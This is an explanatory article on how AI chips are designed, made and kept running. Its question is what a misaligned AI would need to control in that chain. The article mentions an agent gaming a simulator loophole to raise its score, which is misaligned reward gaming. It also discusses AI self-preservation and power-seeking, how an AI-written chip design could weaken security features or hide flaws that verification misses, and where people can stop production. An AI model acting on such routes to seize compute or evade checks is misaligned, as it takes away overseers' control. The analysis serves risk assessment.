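# Chip fabrication and data-center operations as the physical basis a misaligned AI would need to control

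## What AI runs on and why a misaligned AI would need to control it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that run on hardware somebody has to build, power, cool and repair. Most of that hardware consists of AI chips, processors designed to do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. The computing capacity available to an AI system, usually called compute, depends on chips, power, cooling and networks. A handful of companies make the chips, and data centers, buildings full of computers, keep them running.

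A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system acted against the people who run it, it would still need chips and data centers and, today, the workers who maintain them. How much this would limit it, and for how long as companies automate the work, depends on how chips are made and what keeps them running.

### From design file to data center

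An AI chip begins as a set of files. Engineers at a chip designer such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei write down what the chip should do, turn that into an abstract model of its logic, and use design software to translate the model into a physical layout. They design for one manufacturing process, using technical data from the factory. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Most designers don't own a chip factory, so they send the files to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips.

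TSMC makes the chips in a fab, a factory that builds them on silicon wafers. A wafer is a thin disc, typically 300 millimetres across, that carries many chips. Before production starts, specialised machines write the chip layout onto photomasks, which work rather like stencils. One machine then lays a thin film of material on the wafer, and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the coating with ultraviolet light, and etching removes the material that the developed coating leaves exposed. In some places the fab also fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how well it conducts electricity. The fab repeats this process layer by layer, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring that connects them.

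Printing the finest chip patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The whole chipmaking process involves thousands of steps and takes more than three months, according to Li's article for ASML, *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*. A contaminant or faulty machine at any step can lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, so measuring tools inspect the wafers along the way. IAPS describes wafer fabrication as "almost fully automated", but people still oversee it, maintain the machines and work out how to run them better. Much of what follows depends on how far AI could take over this work.

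The patterned wafer usually goes to another facility, where machines cut it into individual chips, test them and encase the good ones. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of very fast memory and comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the memory and processor in a single package. Production is slow even when nothing goes wrong. Finished chips usually go on sale weeks or months after their main parts are fabricated, according to the research group Epoch AI's methodology for its supply estimates.

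A packaged chip is useless until it is installed in a server rack in a building with a large supply of electricity. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center without AI. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so data centers use liquid cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and outdoor cooling equipment then expels the heat. The power comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, and diesel generators provide backup power. The plans for one of the data centers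 serving the AI company Anthropic include 238 of these generators. Individual sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, and Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to the power the computers draw.

### The argument for seeking control

The reasoning that leads from this hardware to a danger has four steps.

1. An AI with almost any long-term goal needs compute to pursue it.
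2. Compute decays without upkeep, and people can switch it off.
3. A misaligned AI with a long-term goal therefore has a reason to secure its compute, against breakdowns and against people.
4. As people hand over functions in the chip and data-center industries, an AI may gain the means to do so without being superintelligent, that is, without vastly exceeding human abilities.

The opening step is a special case of instrumental convergence, an older idea that some things are useful for so many goals that very different agents would have reason to seek them. Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued early on that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Philosophers have since criticized the idea, and some of their objections do weaken it.

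Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that defenders of instrumental convergence tend to conflate. The first is that power would help an agent reach a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that a wide range of agents will pursue power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI might likewise have several goals that limit how far it pursues any one of them.

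The best-known attempt at a mathematical proof, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, relies on counting options. In a toy world, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each containing several states it can move between, or enter a shutdown state it can never leave. If any assignment of rewards to states is shuffled in all possible ways, entering the larger room is the best move at least as often as shutting down, because the room has more states where a high reward could fall. Thorstad replies by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland and which the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would now tend to enter Dreamland and stay there. If that seems absurd because any sophisticated agent would see those states as much the same, then the number of states was also poor evidence about shutdown.

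Compute is clearly useful to an AI, since an AI that is not running achieves nothing further unless someone else finishes the job. But it would not necessarily fight for its compute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even an agent likely to pursue self-preservation will avoid shutdown only given further assumptions. An AI could instead keep its compute by staying useful to its owners. If they gladly pay for its electricity, it has little to gain by seizing the compute until it expects them to stop.

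Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards preserving those desires and leaving less to chance, but he does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim about power and finds "an element of truth" in it. But he also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so knowing which goals are convergent often does little to help predict what an agent will do. It helps more when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that schedules machines in one fab is nowhere near that position, but an AI that ran most of the supply chain might be, so the case for expecting an AI to try to seize compute gets stronger as people hand over more control.

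Experimental evidence on self-preservation and autonomous replication in AI systems is inconclusive. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on how well each measured what it set out to measure and how far its findings apply to real use. They rate self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the behavior. The two available studies on autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself without help, point in opposite directions. None of the 19 studies scored high on applicability to real use, and the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which newer models have far surpassed.

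The claim that compute decays and can be switched off is much less controversial. Parts break, coolant leaks and generators run out of fuel. Chips also become outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model that developers trained on it. Most of those chips still work, but their owners switch because newer ones do more per dollar and per watt. An AI with no competitors could keep using old hardware for as long as it lasted.

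The claim that a misaligned AI could gain the means to control the chip industry depends more on how organisations behave than on what any single AI can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions. In the chip industry, the worrying case combines the two. Companies give AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools or machines) control of one function after another for ordinary business reasons, and a misaligned agent later uses access that nobody would have granted all at once.

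This argument does not require an AI far more intelligent than people. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the more modest claim that fairly limited systems become hard to control once people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. It also stresses that delegation alone does not prove that people have lost control, since they may keep real decision rights and the ability to replace the AI. The last step of the argument is therefore an empirical claim that may be true of some parts of the chain and not others.

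### How much control, and of what kind

"Securing compute" can mean several things of varying difficulty. The easiest is keeping existing compute running, which takes electricity, cooling, spare parts and someone or something to install them. All of these are at the data center or at the power plants and fuel suppliers that support it. An AI that needs only a few months to achieve its goal might not need more than this.

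Replacing failed hardware is a much bigger job, because it requires making new chips once the spares run out. The AI could reuse old design files, so it would not need Nvidia's engineers. But it would still need a working fab, memory and packaging plants, a steady supply of wafers and very pure chemicals, and replacement parts for the manufacturing equipment.

Expansion requires everything that replacement does, on a growing scale, plus more fabs, data centers, power stations and lithography machines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traces the supply chain back to mines for high-purity quartz. She also points out that AIs could first distil themselves into smaller models, or otherwise make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Those gains would eventually run out, and further growth would then require more hardware.

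Operational control and physical independence both matter for each of these aims. Operational control is the power to give commands that machines or staff actually carry out. Physical independence is the ability to keep a facility running without human labour. An AI could have either without the other. Suppose an AI writes every work order at a data center and human technicians follow them. The AI has operational control, but if the technicians walk out, the site will eventually fail. Cotra and Lee discuss an extreme version of this in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. (Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, grants that this could work in theory and hopes people would not put up with it.) Suppose instead that robots swap the parts and service the pumps, but obey only a human operations team. The site then needs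 no human labour, but the AI running on its chips has no operational control.

In a January 2026 essay, Cotra defines self-sufficient AI, the extreme case of physical independence from humans, as a set of AI systems and supporting infrastructure such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely." AIs that were capable of running every power plant through robots might still not qualify if people were running the plants, because if those people died, the AIs might struggle to build the robots in time. Cotra considers it an advantage that the definition depends on actual deployment, since she expects companies to automate their factories soon after AI becomes able to run them. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years, which Lee thinks is far too soon.

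She chose it because of its link to human extinction. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us", so a misaligned AI that meant to survive would have to become self-sufficient first. But an AI that blundered, or whose goal did not require it to outlast humanity, could kill everyone before it was self-sufficient.

Cotra also thinks AIs could be dangerous before they are self-sufficient. They might get the infrastructure they need by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret. She thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks, so she concludes that nobody should wait for a self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place. In the terms used above, operational control could be enough for a takeover, but AIs would also need physical independence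 to survive human extinction.

Three questions apply to every part of the chain, from the designer's software to the pump in the cooling loop: who decides, who does the physical work, and who can stop it. These questions fit the account in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. According to the paper, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with obstacles. For a misaligned AI, a person who can cut the power is one such obstacle. The answers to the three questions can differ even for a single machine. Software may decide when a data center's backup generator starts, but a mechanic has to service it, and a fuel company can stop it by not delivering fuel.

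## Designing chips with AI agents

Chip design involves almost no physical work. Engineers mostly write code and run electronic design automation (EDA) software from companies such as Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. An AI agent can do both from a command line, and chip designers have strong reasons to let it. According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report from the start-up Verkor, bringing a leading-edge design to market costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months.

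### Specification, code and verification

A design begins with a specification of the chip's functions and its targets for speed, power and area. People still decide what the chip has to achieve, but they can now leave out many of the details. Verkor's agent system, Design Conductor, turned a 219-word document requesting a simple processor into a finished layout in 12 hours. When the document didn't limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a processor that handled branches in a program significantly worse.

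A few months later, with newer models, the system needed less guidance. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a request for an accelerator that implements a Google method for compressing the working memory of language models. The request gave the target hardware, a clock rate and some number formats. Over about 80 hours, the agents worked out the architecture and the detailed specification themselves.

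The next step is to write hardware description code, usually in a language such as Verilog. This code looks like software but describes circuits that all operate at once, so models that have mostly seen ordinary programs make mistakes with it. Design Conductor once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter delay in the chip, and corrected itself only after reading a timing report. Even so, agents can now write essentially all of this code. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and revised a whole processor while a human proposed directions, approved the work and decided when to stop.

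Verification means checking that the code meets its specification. It often takes more than half of a project's budget, because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. A serious bug can mean buying new photomasks, and Krishna and colleagues estimate that one set for TSMC's 2-nanometre process costs over $30 million. Design Conductor ran test programs on its processor in simulation and compared the results with those of a trusted software model. One mismatch occurred because the processor had already fetched the instructions after a jump and executed them instead of discarding them. The agents found the cause by writing a script to search the simulation record.

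Larger companies work this way too. Richard Ho, who leads hardware at OpenAI, has described engineers launching hundreds of agents to work on verification, timing and area, according to Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*.

Engineers still set many of the criteria for passing, and the tests have gaps. Verkor had too few servers to test its accelerator on long inputs, so its only test with a complete language model used a context of 64 tokens. ArchAgent, a system that designs processor components, found and exploited a loophole in a popular simulator, according to the abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup. An agent that does this can raise its score without improving the chip, even if it has no hidden long-term goal.

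### Synthesis, layout and sign-off

Synthesis software translates the code into a network of logic gates, which it picks from the foundry's library of standard cells. Placement software then decides where each cell goes on the chip, and routing software connects the cells with metal wires. These programs have many settings, and an agent can run them, read the reports, change the settings and try again all night. If some signals still arrive too late, it can go back and restructure the code, which is very painful for a human team late in a project. Krishna and colleagues changed the timing target after their accelerator's first version was complete, and the agents rebuilt large parts of the design to meet it. They also found that the system sometimes aimed for too high a clock frequency, or proposed complicated code changes where a small fix to a script would have worked. Engineers still set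 the balance between speed, power and area.

Layout is also where machine learning had its first famous success in chip design, and its first big dispute. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, matching or beating human engineers. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that older techniques and a commercial tool often did better. Igor Markov, a researcher at Synopsys, questioned the original evidence more broadly. Google's researchers replied that the San Diego group had used far less computing power and had skipped pre-training, the stage in which the system learns from earlier chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Google DeepMind said in 2024 that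 it had used AlphaChip in three generations of its own AI chips. This suggests the system is useful, but does not settle whether it beats the alternatives. In any case, AlphaChip arranges blocks that people have already designed.

Sign-off is the final round of checks, in which software confirms that the layout matches the intended circuit, signals arrive on time and every shape obeys the foundry's manufacturing rules. Agents can run these checks and repair some violations. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), general-purpose coding agents did this for analog circuits, which handle continuous signals and have long depended on experienced designers. People supplied the specification and acceptance criteria, reviewed layout images at set milestones and commented briefly when they saw a need.

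The last step is tape-out, the release of the finished files to the foundry. It takes little engineering, but someone with authority has to accept the design and pay for it. Small designs can share a manufacturing run, and the barrier for them is already low. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, directing a fleet of agents, got a small design to tape-out in five weeks of evenings and weekends. For a leading AI chip, a company has to commit tens of millions of dollars and secure production capacity. The foundry then turns the layout into mask patterns, a calculation that TSMC speeds up with graphics processors (GPUs).

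### TSMC's AI Design Kit

In November 2026 TSMC presented its AI Design Kit, which is meant to bring agents into much of this work. Foundries have long given customers a process design kit, which holds the rules and technical data for designing on a particular manufacturing process. The new kit adds knowledge in a form that agents can use, including the spacing of metal wires, the heights of standard cells, routing patterns and advice on implementation. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit* (2026), an agent from Cadence or Synopsys can combine this with a short request in plain English and write the scripts that control placement and routing. Engineers can spend weeks preparing such scripts. For harder jobs, TSMC proposes that an orchestrating agent at the customer's site direct other agents to fix timing problems, crowded wiring and rule violations.

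The kit mostly covers physical layout. TSMC has not shown agents taking a chip from architecture to tape-out without people, and customers still need conventional EDA software.

TSMC justifies the kit by pointing to the growing complexity of chip design. A14, the first process the kit supports, has 3.6 times as many design rules as the older N5 and 4.6 times as many standard cells to choose from. Meanwhile, some customers want to cut their development cycles from 18 months to 12, according to Aveek Sarkar, who manages TSMC's alliances with design companies.

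The 12 months is a target customers have set, whereas the growth in rules is an actual count. TSMC also claims that the kit will make digital design three to five times as productive and the repair of rule violations 1.5 times as fast, as Mynavi News (2026) reported from the company's Tokyo workshop. For analog and radio circuits, TSMC claims a gain of up to six times, but it credits earlier automation with a threefold gain, so agents would at most double designers' existing productivity. The company has not published any measured reduction in development time.

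Even if the claims hold up, project times will not shrink by the same factor. If layout takes 6 months of an 18-month project and nothing else changes, a fivefold speedup would cut layout to about 5 weeks, and the project would still take over 13 months. To finish in 12 months, the customers would also have to speed up architecture or verification.

### How far agents have got on their own

Frostbite, which the start-up Architect Labs announced in November 2026, is the strongest case so far of AI agents taking a processor from idea to layout, though nobody has manufactured it. People set the criteria for success and chose 25 test programs, ten of which the agents could use to tune the design. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), the agents began without a design, read research papers, built rough models in Python and settled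 on an idea from 1990 that treats a program as a web of nodes, many of which the chip can process at once. They then wrote a 141-page specification, which the team deleted because the first circuit design showed that many of the specification's numbers were physically impossible.

The agents then worked from a software model of the chip that ran about 200 times as fast as a simulation of the circuit code. The model's early power estimates were off by as much as 250 percent, but repeated calibration brought the error below 5 percent. The agents tried 58 improvements and kept 37, according to IT之家's *美国初创企业公布 AI 自研 CPU 架构 Frostbite，能效是传统处理器的 4.59 倍*. They also wrote more than 800,000 lines of code in the proof language Lean to check the chip's 31 hardware blocks, as Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports.

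In simulation, a cluster of four Frostbite tiles did 3.83 times as much work per watt as a conventional core on the 15 programs that the agents had not seen. The advantage ranged from 1.15 times on one program to 23 times on another, and the conventional core was a modest one, of the kind that phones use for background tasks. Frostbite also cannot run existing software. Still, the agents chose the architecture themselves, which goes well beyond what the first version of Design Conductor did in December 2025. That version built a processor for RISC-V, an established instruction set with many public designs that the underlying models may have seen in training. Verkor's team calls this objection "specious". That processor did not become a physical chip either. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* notes that its layout relied on an academic kit that only models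 a 7-nanometre process.

At least one machine-designed processor has been made in silicon. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a program that worked out a processor's circuits in under five hours from examples of inputs and outputs. The processor ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel chip from the early 1990s, and Fudzilla reported that the team had it made on an old 65-nanometre process. The method did not involve AI agents, and the chip would be impractical for running modern AI.

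Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is a better guide to what AI contributes to hardware that companies will use. TSMC manufactures it on a 3-nanometre process, and OpenAI plans to start deploying it by the end of 2026. People defined the architecture, and Broadcom did much of the work of turning it into silicon. In June, OpenAI (2026) credited its models with speeding up "parts of the design and optimization process". Tom's Hardware reports that AI assistance improved one type of multiplier by 56 percent over a human baseline and made the chip's matrix units, which do most of the arithmetic, 10 percent smaller.

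The best-known figure for the development time of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is nine months from initial design to tape-out. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) specifies that this count begins with the first hardware code. Peddie (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, counts from a blank sheet in mid-2024 and gets about 16 months. Either is fast for a company's first chip. How much AI contributed to the speed is unknown, because nobody built the same chip without it and Broadcom's extensive experience may also have helped.

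More AI developers may soon use their own models in chip design. Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking to build its own chip design effort, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

### What a misaligned AI could gain from controlling design

A misaligned AI could replace broken chips using old design files. New designs would matter mainly for expansion, because they could give it more computation from each wafer.

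When machines and materials limit foundries to a fixed number of AI chip wafers each year, a better chip design raises total compute only gradually. Suppose a year's wafers provide 100 units of compute, data centers already hold 200 units, and a new design gets 30 percent more computation out of each wafer. After a year of production, total compute is 330 units instead of 300, a gain of 10 percent. After a second year, it is 460 instead of 400, a gain of 15 percent. The gain approaches 30 percent as old chips retire, but a single improvement never takes it higher. The new design must also go through verification, tape-out, and months of fabrication and packaging before it adds any compute.

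Better circuits alone might not deliver 30 percent. If matrix units took up half of a chip, making them 10 percent smaller would free only 5 percent of its area. A new architecture could do more, but many published efficiency gains are measured per watt rather than per unit of silicon area. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that on the model DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño did about 1.7 times as much work per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB300 at peak throughput. Its rated power is half as high, so each chip did about 17 percent less work. A chip like that would help an AI short of electricity a lot, but the per-kilowatt comparison doesn't show whether it would help one short of wafers, because it leaves out how much silicon each chip takes up.

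Better software might be a faster way to get more compute. AI-written code for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as human experts' versions. The speedup for the whole model is smaller, but it requires no new wafers and can take effect on installed chips as soon as someone loads the code.

An AI that controlled chip design would also have some influence over security features. A chip can, for example, block software that lacks a valid signature or stop one program from reading another's memory. People could rely on such features to limit what an AI does with its hardware. A misaligned AI that wrote the design could leave out or weaken these features, but only in chips made afterwards.

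Whether anyone would notice a hidden flaw depends on who checks the chip. Ordinary verification is much better at showing that a chip does what the specification requires than at showing that it does nothing else. Frostbite's agents added a feature that nobody had asked for, in which idle tiles take work from busy neighbours. The team spotted this useful addition, but someone hiding a flaw would try to make it much less conspicuous. Formal proofs help only with properties that somebody has thought to write down. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) lists as open questions how to automate security checks for AI accelerators and how to keep AI-generated checks free of hallucinations. Its case study covers a single module of one open-source accelerator.

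Companies could have people review the designs more closely, or have agents from a different developer check them. But Krishna and colleagues already find close review to be the major bottleneck in their work, and the only remedy they have found is for designers to think through the main constraints on speed, power and area before the agents start. That probably saves a lot of time, but it would not reveal an unwanted circuit in the finished layout. Customers who want their chips six months sooner will also be tempted to review less.

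For now, people can stop a design at several points. The chip company can refuse to approve the tape-out, its managers can decline to pay for the masks, and TSMC can turn down the order. An AI that controlled every design tool at OpenAI would still need Broadcom's help with implementation and TSMC's fabs to make a single Jalapeño chip.

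## Controlling processes and scheduling in a chip factory

After a foundry accepts a design and makes the masks, the wafers enter a fab where software already makes most routine decisions. It assigns wafers to machines, sends the settings, monitors the sensors and corrects small errors. An AI that took over this work would mostly replace other programs, so few people might notice the change. Finding settings that produce good chips in the first place is harder, and engineers still do much of that.

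### The software that runs a fab

The central program is the manufacturing execution system. It records which steps each wafer has been through and which comes next. Wafers travel in sealed pods that hold up to 25, and the wafers that move together form a lot. For each step on a lot's route, the system stores which machines may perform it and which recipe they should run. A recipe is a list of machine settings, such as gas flows, pressure, power, temperature and time.

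In a modern fab, a lot can move from one machine to the next without anyone touching its pod. When a lot leaves an etching machine, for example, the execution system marks the etch as complete and looks up the next step, which here is cleaning. A dispatching program picks a cleaning machine and determines whether this lot or another should go first. A vehicle hanging from a ceiling rail collects the pod and lowers it onto the machine, which reads the pod's identity tag. The execution system then selects the recipe, and the machine starts.

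Dispatching is difficult because every lot returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times as the fab builds up the layers, and competes for them with lots at other stages. Wafers can also wait only a limited time before some steps. A freshly cleaned wafer that waits too long grows a film of oxide, and the fab may have to clean it again or scrap it. A simple rule, such as serving the most overdue lot first, ignores most of these constraints. At a workshop held by the industry association SEMI, speakers described agents that learn new routes through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, here based on yield, machine use, total production time and the waiting limits.

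The machines come from rival companies but share a communication standard called SECS/GEM. *SemiFA* (2026), a paper on automated failure analysis, lists ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron among the makers that support it. The standard carries alarms, state changes, sensor readings and recipe parameters, so an AI with access to it would not need a different method of communicating with each machine.

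Two other kinds of program monitor the process itself. Fault detection compares the sensor readings from each run with the normal pattern, and it can stop the machine or put the lot on hold. Virtual metrology uses the same sensor data to predict measurements such as film thickness, because measuring every wafer after every step would take far too long. In one example from the SEMI workshop, a model predicted the frequency of radio filters from earlier process data with an error below 0.02 percent. Such predictions are reliable only while the machine behaves as it did when engineers collected the data, so fabs still measure a sample of wafers.

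### Correcting a process from run to run

Machines drift as residue builds up on their walls and parts wear. Run-to-run control compensates by changing the recipe slightly between runs. Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, set out one of the most basic versions, which assumes that the outcome y depends on one setting u in a straight line:

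y = a + bu

Here b is how strongly the outcome responds to the setting, and a is an offset that can drift. Engineers work out b in advance, and the controller keeps a running estimate of a. After each run, it compares the measured outcome with what the setting alone should have produced, updates the estimate, and picks the next setting to hit the target T:

a' = w(y - bu) + (1 - w)a

u' = (T - a')/b

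The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much the latest measurement counts.

Take an etch that should remove 50 nanometres (nm) of material at 2 nm per second. The controller starts with an estimated offset of 0, but the machine in fact removes an extra 2 nm each time. With w = 0.5, the first three runs go like this:

| Run | Estimated offset (nm) | Etch time (seconds) | Depth (nm) | Error (nm) |
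|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 24.5 | 51 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 24.25 | 50.5 | 0.5 |

The error halves with every run. A weight of 1 would remove it after one run, but the controller would also react fully to random measurement errors.

Late measurements cause a different problem. Most measuring happens away from the machine, and Ai and colleagues describe it as "often slow, inconsistent, or skipped by operators". If the controller's model of the machine is roughly right, a delay only slows the correction. But suppose the etch removes 7 nm per second while the controller still assumes 2. By the paper's equations, with w = 0.5, errors would shrink by a quarter each run if every measurement arrived immediately. If each arrived one run late, the depth would swing above and below the target, and the swings would grow by about 12 percent a run.

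The controller also depends entirely on the gauge. If the gauge reads 1 nm too deep, the controller shortens the etch until the reading is 50 nm, and every wafer is etched to 49 nm but recorded as on target.

Errors this small matter because a chip has to survive so many steps. If it goes through 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, the yield is about 90 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the yield is about 37 percent. This is a simplification, because real defects tend to cluster and some chips have spare circuits. A single step can do as much damage as a small decline everywhere. If one step in the first example starts to ruin half the chips, the yield drops from 90 to 45 percent. Whoever runs the fab therefore has to keep every step under control, because sabotaging just one would be enough to cause this kind of loss.

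### AI in fabs now, and the plans for 2030

In June, NVIDIA (2026) announced that TSMC was using NVIDIA software and processors for lithography calculations, process control, scheduling and defect inspection. For process control, machine learning picks out the inputs that matter most for a prediction from hundreds of thousands of parameters across thousands of steps. For inspection, image models sort defects a few nanometres across and reduce the time TSMC spends labelling new examples when a process changes.

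The announcement gives figures for lithography, where graphics processors improve cost or turnaround time by 20 to 50 percent over conventional ones, but for scheduling it reports only "notable improvements". It is a supplier's press release about a customer that makes the supplier's chips. Even taken at face value, it describes faster and better calculation inside systems that TSMC already had, without any general-purpose agent in charge. TSMC is still only exploring FabTwin, a virtual copy of a fab for testing machine layouts before moving the real machines.

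The memory maker SK hynix is giving agents a more direct role. According to TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*, which relays reporting by the Korean outlet The Elec, the company has begun to deploy agents in stages on its back-end lines in Cheongju, which handle the later steps of production. It is testing whether they are effective and reliable and expects to finish by the end of the year. It has not disclosed which machines are involved. A separate system, still in development in September, finds problems on production lines, analyses their causes and recommends a response. Employees make the final decision, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix bets on 3-D stacking as next frontier in AI memory* (2026).

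It is less clear how long they will keep making it. TrendForce also reports that SK hynix has tied the performance targets of the employees who qualify equipment to the successful validation and deployment of AI software. The people best placed to reject an unreliable agent therefore have a personal reason to approve it, even if everyone involved is acting in good faith.

SK hynix aims to have an "autonomous fab", a factory that learns and makes decisions by itself, by 2030. As ZDNet Korea's *SK하이닉스, 2030년 '자율형 팹' 구축 추진…"AI로 제조 혁신"* (2026) reports, the plan combines software that captures engineers' judgment, robots and smarter transport for the physical work, and a simulated copy of the fab. An SK hynix vice president said the software had already cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than 50 percent. The robots and transport are expected to reduce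 the stock of spare parts by about 30 percent. A fab could meet this target and still employ many technicians, because the target concerns decisions at least as much as labour.

Samsung (2026) also aims to turn all its global manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, but the announcement doesn't set a separate goal for chip fabs. In the fuller text in Zawya's *Samsung Electronics announces strategy to transition global manufacturing into 'AI-Driven Factories'*, Samsung promises agents for quality control, production and logistics, humanoid and specialised robots, and safety mechanisms built in from the start.

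Samsung's chip business shares process data in real time with more than 60 partner companies, mostly equipment suppliers, to prepare for an eventual unmanned fab, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 소부장 협력사와 데이터 공유 생태계 만든다*. TrendForce adds that Samsung now requires suppliers to include AI agents as standard in newly ordered equipment. A fab may therefore contain agents from dozens of companies, each with its own software and perhaps its own model. That would make it harder for any one AI to control the whole fab, unless many of the suppliers build on the same model or one agent directs the others.

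### Can AI develop a process?

Running a known recipe is much easier than finding a new one. In 2023, the best evidence on whether algorithms could find new ones came from Lam Research, which makes etching equipment. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) turned the task into a game in which players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. They chose 11 settings, including pressure, power, temperature and the flow of several gases, and a simulator returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost a virtual $1,000, plus another $1,000 for each batch, and a random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting the target.

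Six process engineers with PhDs took part. The senior engineers spent roughly half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. The team compared them with three Bayesian optimization algorithms, which fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next experiment. The team ran each algorithm 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. The team let one of the others keep running, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

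The algorithms did much better when the expert started the search and narrowed the range of settings before handing over to them. The median cost fell to $52,000 with the best algorithm and the best-timed handover. It was higher if the handover came too early, because the algorithm had too little guidance, or too late, because money was wasted on the expert's slow fine-tuning. Kanarik and colleagues concluded that human expertise would remain essential "for the foreseeable future".

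That conclusion applies to the algorithms tested, which began the game knowing nothing about plasma, chemistry or etching and could not use the pictures. Language models start with a great deal of textbook knowledge on these subjects. The 2023 result is therefore poor evidence about what current AI can do, though later work has not settled the question either.

*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that found an etch recipe in five tries, against 20 for Lam's combination of human and algorithm and 84 for a senior engineer. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the 20 and the 84 come from Lam's study, which used a different simulation, and the new method had been trained on a model of the machine before the count began.

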